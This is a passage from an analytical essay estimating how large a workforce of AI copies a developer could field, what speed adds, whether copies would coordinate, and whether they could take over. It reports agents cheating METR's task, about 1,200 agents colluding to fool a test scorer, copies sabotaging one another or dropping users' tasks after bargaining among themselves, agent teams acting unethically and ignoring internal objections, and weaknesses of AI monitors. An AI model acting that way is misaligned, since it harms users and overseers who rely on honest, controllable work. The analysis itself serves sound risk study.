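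The largest recent estimate, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole world. Li and Bye projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, from 2025 through 2027. They converted these shipments into chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. For the most capable models, this gave 33 to 171 million agents at a time, the range given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Running nonstop, each agent would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a normal working week, so together they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

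No single company could use all of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, or under a tenth each on average. A developer with that share could run enough agents to work as many hours as perhaps 10 to 70 million employees. This comparison doesn't account for how much an agent gets done in an hour. Some projections assume much faster copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

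### Why the real number could be much lower

The chips in these estimates are already in use. The 19 trillion tokens a day in Epoch AI's estimate were mostly ChatGPT's answers to its users, so to put 7 million digital workers on its own projects, OpenAI would have had to cut those users off or take chips away from training and experiments. Training and experiments used more than half of its compute, but diverting those chips would have slowed work on its next model. A developer under commercial pressure would probably give copies only part of its capacity at first.

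Raw token counts can also exaggerate how much work AI systems do. An agent on a long task repeatedly rereads its stored notes and instructions. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from such stored text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Dividing OpenRouter's total by the number of tokens in a human day's thinking would therefore count mostly rereading. Stored text takes much less computation to process than new text, but it uses memory, so it still limits how many agents a chip can run.

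A larger problem is that the number of tokens per worker-day may vary with the task. AI is very cheap on short, well-defined tasks. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. On harder, more open-ended work, the cost of matching a person can rise steeply, and past some point a model may be unable to do so at any price.

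METR measured this in 2026 with what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an AI agent produces more improvement than a human researcher for the same money, and above which it produces less. The test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people had spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, which is roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

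METR then gave six AI models the same task, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, which made the training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. Some of the models tried to cheat. GPT-5 achieved nothing that held up when METR checked it. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers were copies of GPT-5, so on this task they would have amounted to an effective workforce of close to zero, however many tokens they produced.

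The result is more a warning about the method than a measure of AI at the end of 2026. The agents started from a version that volunteers had already spent two years improving, which left few easy gains. METR did not test the more capable models released since, or people and AI working together. But newer models also fall short of professionals on ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the leading Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*).

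Until a model reaches that standard, estimates of millions of digital workers apply only to the tasks the model can already do. Assuming human-level capability removes this restriction but leaves open how much a human-level copy would cost to run.

### Low, middle and high cases

The evidence is compatible with an effective workforce of anywhere from tens of thousands to well over a hundred million for a single developer the size of OpenAI in late 2026. In the low case, bigger models have used up all the growth in capacity since 2025, customers take 90% of capacity, and human-level work needs ten times as many tokens as Epoch AI's median implies. The middle case uses Epoch AI's median, with token output growing in line with OpenAI's chips and half of it going to the copies. In the high case, OpenAI's capacity has grown as fast as the world's, customers get none of it, and the copies need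 as little compute as Chan and colleagues assume. The shares of capacity are guesses, and a tenfold error in tokens per worker-day would change any result tenfold.

Even in the low case, one company would start with about seven times as many AI workers as the leading AI companies have human employees combined. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the same spending would buy over 900,000 AI workers a year later.

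| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the chips could produce per day | 19 trillion | 30 trillion | 87 trillion |
| Share available to the copies | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Tokens per worker-day | 27 million | 2.7 million | 500,000 |
| Effective workforce | about 70,000 | about 6 million | about 170 million |
| For comparison | Staff of all leading AI companies: about 10,000 | World's largest employer: 2.1 million | Knowledge workers in the United States: about 100 million |

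## Estimating what speed adds

An effective workforce estimate measures how much work a set of copies could do in a day, but not how soon they would finish any one task. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of 7 million digital workers leaves out how fast the systems run. Speed matters separately because some tasks have steps that must be done in order, and because an attacker who needs a night leaves a defender much less time than one who needs a month.

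Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through a sequence of steps, while total output is what all the copies produce together. A developer can trade one for the other on the same chips.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can read them once for a whole batch of requests and add a token to each. With a smaller batch, each request gets its next token sooner, so each copy of the model runs faster. But the chip produces fewer tokens in total because some of its capacity goes unused.

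Prices give an idea of how speed trades off against the number of copies. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. If prices follow costs, the same budget buys half as many tokens in fast mode. At that top speed, each copy also uses tokens 2.5 times as quickly, so the budget can run only a fifth as many copies.

Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI comes to about 220 million tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 8 tokens a second. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures the speed and price of AI models, puts that model at about 62 tokens a second, or 55 to 69 depending on how much effort the user asks for. The table applies these speeds to OpenAI's 220 million tokens. Its figures come from different companies and years, so it only illustrates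 the trade-off.

| Speed of each copy | Tokens per second | Copies at once | Time for one copy to write 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thought | 8 | 26 million | 33 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 3.5 million | 4.5 hours |
| 2.5 times faster, at twice the cost per token | 155 | 700,000 | 1.8 hours |

The developer gives up total output only in the last row. Fast copies are also more flexible. One copy running ten times as fast can do ten independent jobs in turn and finish them as soon as ten slower copies would, but ten slower copies can't finish one long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time.

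### How long a copy takes to finish a task

At 62 tokens a second, Fable 5.1 writes about seven and a half times as fast as a person thinks, but it may also need far more tokens for the same work. The time for a task depends on both:

- Time = tokens the task needs ÷ tokens per second

GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do software work that takes a person an hour. At 62 tokens a second, that would take between 27 minutes and four and a half hours, so the copy is somewhere between twice as fast as the person and four and a half times slower. If Fable 5.2 in fast mode reached 155 tokens a second, the same number of tokens would take between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours.

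Longer tasks probably don't change this much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared what METR's test runs cost with what people would have charged for the same tasks. Among tasks the models completed, the ratio of model cost to human cost was no higher for long tasks than for short ones, which suggests that token use grows roughly in line with task length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, a more favourable result than the division gives. Agents often write working code in one go and have less to look up, so they take fewer steps. Both results can be right if successful runs use tokens near the bottom of the range, or if the copies ran faster than 62 tokens a second. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much between the companies that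 host the models. It also thinks its human times are probably too long, since the people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. The agents' speed advantage would be smaller against an experienced colleague.

Newer models need fewer tokens, but that doesn't always save time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the two models the same score on the firm's set of benchmarks and reports that Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task, while Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. At equal speeds, Astra would finish in about a third of the time. But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 19.2 minutes per task for Astra, about as long as Fable 5.1 would need to write 78,000 tokens at its top speed. The comparison is rough because the firm revises its set of benchmarks from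 time to time.

Timing models directly avoids the problem. Ruby on Rails (2026), a web software project, ran a set of coding tasks on 17 models. Fable 5.1 and the older Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 took a median of 5.4 minutes and Opus 5 took 9.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of tasks that involve operating ordinary programs on a screen, in which Astra took about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor took 75. Astra also succeeded more often. So one generation of models can nearly halve the time, though neither test measured how long people would take.

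### Working nights and weekends

A copy also works around the clock, which gives it a further factor of 4.2 over an employee with a 40-hour week. For a job that takes a person one such week, a copy at the favourable end of the range, a little over twice as fast as the person, needs about 18 hours. If it starts on Monday morning, it finishes before Tuesday morning. A copy at the slow end, which takes four and a half times as long as the person, would finish in about seven and a half days, close to the person's pace.

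Human teams can also work in shifts, so the 4.2-fold advantage applies more to one person than to an organisation. It shrinks whenever the copy has to wait for somebody who is asleep. A copy can only use the extra hours if it can stay on a task without losing track of it, which agents have only recently managed. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to run ambiguous engineering work for days.

### The limit on speed-up

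Most projects include work that a fast thinker can't hurry, such as a chemical reaction or a wait for someone else's signature. If that work makes up a fifth of a project, the whole project can go at most five times faster, even if everything else takes no time at all. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Where *f* is the share of the time that becomes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes:

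- Speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to hardware design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time generating a design and AI makes that stage 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Infinitely fast generation would make it 1.25 times faster. The gain could be zero if the design would have had to wait for a scheduled review anyway.

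The formula can also be too pessimistic. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research but calls the analysis simplistic because it treats the bottlenecks as fixed. People reorganise their work when one part becomes much faster. A laboratory with unlimited analysis might choose fewer and better experiments, which would shrink the slow share of its work. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the strength of the bottlenecks as something for economists to measure, alongside the share of tasks AI can do and how productive it is at them.

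The figures below use the fast-mode estimate above, in which a copy does an hour of human work in 11 minutes, about 5.6 times as fast as a person. The shares are assumptions.

| Project | Share of time the copy can speed up | Speed-up with a copy 5.6 times as fast | Most that any speed could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software task: seven hours of thinking and typing, one hour of waiting for tests and a reviewer | 88% | 3.6 | 8 |
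| Laboratory project: 40% planning, analysis and writing, 60% experiments | 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Redesign of a factory: in each round, a week of design and three weeks of installation and trials | 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the software case, speed helps a lot, and more speed would help further. A developer could also easily cut the waiting by letting another copy do the review. The 40% in the laboratory case comes from an example by Duraisamy, where making that share of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65%. A year's project would still take more than seven months.

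Claims about AI in science often concern how much work gets done, not how soon it is finished. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* collects several. Early users of Kosmos, a research system, estimated that it does six months' research in a day, and Demis Hassabis described AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a billion years of PhD time in one year. Predicting one protein's shape doesn't require knowing another's, so AlphaFold could predict a huge number at once. A series of experiments in which each result decides what to try next would gain much less.

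*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of new insights, each depending on the last, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about ten times, which roughly matches the prediction. The paper argues that adding agents can't shorten the chain. But a human-level copy that thinks faster could, since having insights is thinking too. No copy could shorten the time that cells take to grow and patients take to respond, and that may well be more than 10% of the work.

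### When more copies don't help

METR distinguishes the two kinds of work when it explains what it counts as a long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make a related point about computation, arguing that serial computation matters as well as the parallel kind on which machine learning has mostly relied.

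Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares two versions of a hypothetical company. In one, everybody works several times faster, which is called serial labour acceleration. In the other, the company has several times as many people with similar skills and knowledge, which is called parallel labour acceleration. Redwood Research considers the parallel kind much less useful for the same multiple.

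Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce one result between them. His example is speeding up production at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the project, productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, and it will probably take several such rounds. Unlike extra engineers alone, an accurate simulation of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might rebuild the line faster.

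Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research workforce or the technology for using that workforce all at once. Once AI automates research, the workforce could grow very fast, and then the outcome depends on how quickly the technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the workforce, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
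- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell shows that AI researchers can't avoid the problem by trying every idea at the same time. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every possible model would take a structure that light couldn't cross in the age of the universe. Researchers have to learn from earlier experiments where to look, and some computations within an experiment must wait for others. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, while faster chips can shorten each one.

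Nobody has measured how much this bottleneck matters. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and he doesn't claim that the bottleneck will delay an intelligence explosion. To measure its effect, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. One candidate problem is the model-training contest that METR used to test agents. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements there made the training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% each on average. If each improvement had needed a day of testing and depended on the one before, the work would have taken at least 82 days, however many copies of an agent worked on it. Enough copies might have found them all in a day if the improvements had been independent.

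The truth for that contest is probably in between. Two of its most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, and many copies could try such ideas at the same time. But copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but that running an agent twice doesn't give two weeks' worth. It compares such an agent to a robot in an orchard that can reach only the low apples. Human-level copies could by assumption find improvements as difficult as those a professional finds, but a thousand copies might still all pursue the same one.

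### The dog that thinks faster

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Toby Walsh, 2016) objects to the expectation that faster computers will become more intelligent. Adapting an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not let a machine skip.

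Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently, since its brain is built much like ours. He added that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow for live speech recognition but would manage it if it ran faster. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the processor needs a speech recognition program that someone has already written, and nobody has written the equivalent for a dog's brain. Yampolskiy says the question remains speculation without an experiment on a simulated dog.

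An argument at human-level capability doesn't depend on settling this. By assumption, the copy can already play chess, write software or plan a campaign as well as a capable professional, and the only question is how soon it finishes. A player who gets ten times as long for each move plays better chess. Everitt and colleagues mention another reply, that a human brain might be emulated on a computer. An emulation that ran faster than the original brain would be a fast-thinking human from the start.

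The objection still limits what speed can explain, because a fast copy can't do what no professional could do with any amount of time. Walsh's remark about experience also still partly holds. A copy in an unfamiliar situation may have to try something and see how people react, and they will react at their usual speed.

### Where speed makes AI more dangerous

Speed raises risk most when an attacker can do nearly everything on a computer and the people trying to stop it can't, as in cyberattacks. METR finds agents several times faster than people in fields including cybersecurity, and Anthropic warns that someone could misuse abilities like Fable 5.2's for wide-reaching cyberattacks. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled person 40 hours. A copy 5.6 times as fast needs about seven, so it could start after the staff go home and finish before they return. The defenders can also use fast copies to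 find weaknesses first or watch the network at night. But installing a repair often means testing it, getting permission and switching off something customers are using, which gives the attacker more time.

Crises that develop over hours, such as a bank run or a military confrontation, might be affected in the same way. Officials have to read reports, meet and consult allies before they act. A government or company with fast AI copies could work through its options while the other side was still meeting. This may tempt both sides to let AI decide so they don't fall behind. If they did, a mistake would spread before anyone had time to notice it. The advantage is smaller when the next move involves ships or troops, which would still take as long to arrive.

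Speed also makes human oversight harder. A copy that wrote 62 tokens a second all week would produce as much text as about 31 people could think through in a 40-hour week, using Epoch AI's rate for human thought. A developer with a million such copies couldn't hire enough reviewers and would have to check a small sample or let other AI systems do the reading. Copies now write roughly ten times as fast as people think, though their lead on finished tasks may be smaller. People can't practically read everything at that speed, but they still have time to stop a copy partway through a long job if something alerts them.

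Speed adds much less to dangers that depend on physical work or on slow decisions by many people. A group making a biological weapon has to grow and test the organism, and a government building a robot army needs factories, so both resemble the laboratory and factory cases more than the software case. The gradual replacement of human workers depends on how quickly employers and customers accept AI, and they probably care more about the price of a copy than about whether it finishes a report in ten minutes or two hours.

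## Would many copies act together?

Six million AI workers, the middle estimate for one large developer, would threaten human control only if a large share of them worked towards the same goal. If each copy just did its own customer's job, the number of copies would matter for the economy but not for the risk of takeover. Karnofsky's conclusion depends on his assumption that the copies would coordinate.

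Copies could fail to act together for different reasons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* separates miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. It also describes collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people don't want, as when competing sellers fix prices. A takeover by the copies would be collusion on a huge scale, and either miscoordination or conflict among them could stop it.

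### One file, one set of faults

Every copy runs on the same weights, so if training produces a harmful tendency, all of them have it. Suppose the chance of that is 10%. If a company trained 1,000 systems independently, about 100 would have the tendency, and the other 900 might notice and report them. With 1,000 copies of one system, the average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 have the tendency and a 90% chance that none do. Shared weights also help the developer, because finding the tendency in one copy means finding it in all of them, and one round of retraining can fix them all. But if the developer's tests miss it, there are no unaffected copies to notice and report it.

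Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how alike copies can be. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Copies can also cooperate without talking. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Cutting off communication between copies may therefore not be enough to stop them colluding.

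But acting alike is different from acting together, because most joint work requires people to do different things. Eighteen agents that pick the same name get in each other's way. When Anthropic's agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. They also did badly at a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. Identical players might have done well if each had reasoned that the other would choose as it did, which makes cooperating the better choice.

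Copies also share information more easily than people do. They can read from and write to the same database, and a developer can duplicate an agent along with everything it has learned about a job.

### Goals that unite copies and goals that divide them

A copy's behavior depends on its instructions and what it has read since it started, as well as on its weights. Even copies with the same goal can become rivals if the goal refers to the copy itself. Two copies that each aim to keep themselves running will compete if only one chip is left, while two that aim for the same outcome in the world can agree that one of them should stop.

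| What each copy wants | What follows when copies meet |
|---|---|
| "I keep running" | They compete when chips are short |
| "My user's task gets done" | They cooperate if the tasks are compatible |
| "This model stays in use" | Some may accept shutdown to protect the others |
| "The world ends up a certain way" | They want the same outcome and can divide the work |

Anthropic tested how copies of a model act when their tasks conflict. It gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Copies of every model tested assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Anthropic ran the four-hour test 120 times per model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy locking out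 the others or never settled. Copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, although some locked the others out first.

This is good evidence that identical weights don't guarantee cooperation, but it is less reassuring than it looks. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. More capable copies may be able to resolve conflicts by bargaining with each other, without any say from the people who gave them their instructions.

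People with selfish goals also cooperate, in companies and in armies, because wages, contracts and the threat of punishment make it worthwhile. Copies could strike similar deals, but Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Selfish copies would have to trust one another to share the gains after a takeover, when nobody could enforce the agreement.

Several companies' models would also be in use at the same time, so copies of one model would have to outcompete the others or win them over. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies doesn't help if all the AIs want something different from what people want and will work together. That is true, but identical weights can't explain why different companies' models would cooperate. They would have to arrive at compatible goals separately, perhaps because their developers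 use similar methods and data, or else make a deal.

### Large jobs that teams of copies have finished

Teams of copies can now do very large jobs together. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 1995. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days, wrote about 6 billion tokens and produced 13 million lines of Lean. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped collaborating. The agents succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had designed. It kept a map of which statements depended on which, so any agent could see what was ready to work on. Peng's mathematical guidance was limited to occasional short instructions about what to finish next.

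Two months later Anthropic repeated the job without the platform and without a researcher steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours. People still did some of the preparation, giving the team 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

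The lead spent its first ten minutes setting up shared tables for tasks, plans and notes, according to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). After about 27 minutes, it postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard and moved nearly all the helpers to ten easier ones. Later they began creating and claiming tasks without waiting for orders. For the hardest part, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of success, about 750 helpers split the problem into 2,418 smaller ones.

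Coordination reduced efficiency. The first Fermat team kept only part of its early work, and when Anthropic tried to run about 100 agents on a single machine, more than half the runs crashed or had to restart. The thousand agents finished about nine times faster than the first team, but there were between 10 and 40 times as many of them, and they had a newer model and some results to reuse. They wrote about 2 billion tokens, or roughly 19 a second each. That is less than a third of Fable 5.1's normal writing speed, so the agents probably spent much of their time reading, waiting for Lean to check their work or waiting for each other.

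People were more involved in producing a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, by around 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of about 43.1 million lines. They also had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published argument. Software projects can work with less supervision. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that can compile the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

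All of these jobs split into pieces that a computer can check. If one agent's proof is wrong, Lean rejects it before anyone builds on it. No program can check a plan to deceive a government in this way, and a mistake by one copy could expose all the others. People also chose the goal in each case, so the projects are evidence that copies can coordinate, but not that they would choose a shared goal themselves.

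### Where teams of copies struggle

Copies do much worse when nothing checks the pieces of their work for them. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Larger teams got a smaller share of their work into the finished game, and the share fell most steeply for the older models. A team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and completed few of them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem mostly by keeping to their own files, and only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and finished most of their changes. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

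Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had similar trouble when researchers asked them to build a civilisation in Minecraft. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, four of them spent 11 minutes appointing an official to fertilise one block of wheat.

Copies can also fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four copies a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, and each copy also had facts of its own that the group needed. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

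We can't tell from these results whether copies cooperate better with each other than with other models. All of Anthropic's agents were Claude models, and the Minecraft study had GPT agents play against Claude agents but never put both on the same team. A direct test would give the same task to single-model teams and to mixed teams of equal ability, then compare how often their members shared information, kept promises or covered for each other. If mixed teams cooperated just as well, using models from several companies would offer less protection against a takeover.

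### Cooperation without instructions

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation coordinated outside their instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they were trying to get a test's automatic scorer to accept cheating. According to *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (Infobae, 2026), more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in because they thought it would be useful to the group, even though they knew it was outside their task. Some put the group's success ahead of their own results (*We're now relying on AI to police AI*, Mother Jones, 2026), and more than one of OpenAI's models took part.

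The incident is strong evidence that separate assignments won't keep agents from acting together, but weaker evidence that they share a lasting aim. The agents faced similar tests and all had a reason to beat the scorer, so their common purpose could have come from the assignment and ended with it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". How far one agrees with her depends on whether agents that break rules together to pass a test would also do so for a goal nobody had assigned them, and the incident can't show that.

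Copies can also cause harm together without sharing a harmful aim. Infobae reports a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme that compared single agents with teams on 12 simulated business and software tasks. The teams did better commercially and worse ethically on every task. When a bank asked for more profitable loans, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while a team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Each team member had focused on its own part of the job. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with earlier models, so better training may help. Still, testing one copy alone isn't enough to predict what a team will do. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that safeguards on individual agents cannot by themselves prevent collusion and conformity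 in groups.

### Setting copies to watch one another

A developer can use some copies to check the others. During the second Fermat project, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

Large conspiracies among people are hard to keep secret. If each of 1,000 conspirators independently had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody would report it would be about 0.004%. Copies don't decide independently. If they all had the same reasons and the same information, perhaps all of them would report it or none would, and the chance of silence could be as high as 99%. Giving copies different instructions and information makes their decisions less alike, which lowers that chance. Using a different model to monitor the copies should help more, since it is less likely to have the same fault.

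Investigators of the July incident had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They didn't catch it lying but said they were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". A monitor also needs the power to stop the work. In the study by Anthropic and MATS, some team members raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored them or left them out of later conversations.

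## Testing the argument that AI could take over

Copies that organised themselves and got past a monitor would still have to win. Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes argues that human-level AIs could, and he means a literal defeat, in which AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has five premises:

1. Soon after a developer builds human-level AI, a very large number of copies are running.
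2. The copies act together against people.
3. They gain money, computers and human allies.
4. People can no longer shut them all down.
5. Human defenders can't stop them, even with some AIs on their side.

Karnofsky argues for four of these and assumes the second.

The first premise is only about the number of AIs. The third requires professional skill, which human-level AIs are assumed to have, and enough copies to earn a lot of money or influence many people. Speed matters most for the fourth, because the copies would have to secure themselves before people reacted. The fifth compares the AIs with the people defending against them, so skill, speed and number help the AIs only if the defenders don't gain as much from AIs of their own.

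None of the five requires a copy that works better than a capable professional, though Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he was picturing copies as able as the most capable humans.

### How many copies would it take?

The several hundred million AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. He treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies until there were billions.

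The estimates for one large developer in late 2026 are smaller. The high estimate, 170 million, is about 3% of working-age people. The middle estimate, 6 million, is about three times the staff of the world's largest employer. A company of that size would be very influential, but if all its employees turned hostile at once, governments would still have far more people, money and weapons.

Many of the copies would also have to keep doing their ordinary jobs to avoid suspicion. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that total AI labour matters less than the part that AIs direct at their own goals. As a measure of a large effort, she uses the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs. If the copies could divert 1% of their work without anyone noticing, only the high estimate would give them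 more labour than the Manhattan Project had. The last three rows of the table are judgements.

| | 70,000 copies | 6 million | 170 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' worth of effort if 1% goes unnoticed | 700 | 60,000 | 1.7 million |
| Could they gain money and allies? | Yes, on the scale of a company | Yes, in several industries | Yes, on the scale of a large country |
| Could they become hard to shut down? | Only by multiplying elsewhere | Perhaps, where people depend on them | Probably, if they work throughout the economy |
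| Could they beat the defenders? | Very unlikely | Unlikely unless other companies' AIs join | Possible, mainly if other AIs join |

Some readers accept Karnofsky's conclusion but doubt that the huge number of AI copies is the main reason it holds. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees could not write their job descriptions, let alone organise them. A million drones watching a city would be easier to direct than a thousand office workers whose tasks have to be done in the right order. Even brilliant inventions would have to go through prototypes, trials, regulators and sales teams before they earned much, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

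On this view, international rivalry matters more. A government that feared losing the race to human-level AI would probably pay for the work itself and move it to protected sites with their own power supply. It would want the copies for weapons research, surveillance and control of resources. Those copies would already be where outsiders couldn't easily shut them down, and a few thousand of them might be more dangerous than 100 million copies answering customers' emails.

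This version is more plausible at the low estimate than Karnofsky's own, but it depends on people giving AIs access. Its defenders need to explain why a government would trust AIs with so much, and the fear of falling behind only partly explains it.

### Money, allies and the lack of a body

Karnofsky expects each copy to have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader, and the copies together to build a "virtual economy" that might be at least as big as the human one. Growth could be quick at first. If a copy costs $10 an hour to run and sells an hour's work for $50, it could pay for five copies, and a thousand copies could pass 100,000 after three rounds. But the price of their work would fall as more of them offered it, and they would soon run out of spare chips to rent and have to outbid other users for the rest.

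The copies would also have to keep what they earned. Grace expects companies to own AIs and take the proceeds of their work, since AIs presumably don't need wages to motivate them. AIs might also lack the right to own property, sign contracts or vote. Then AI could do a great deal of valuable work without gaining any power. Karnofsky's copies would have to take other people's resources or find people willing to hold property for them, and both would leave evidence for investigators.

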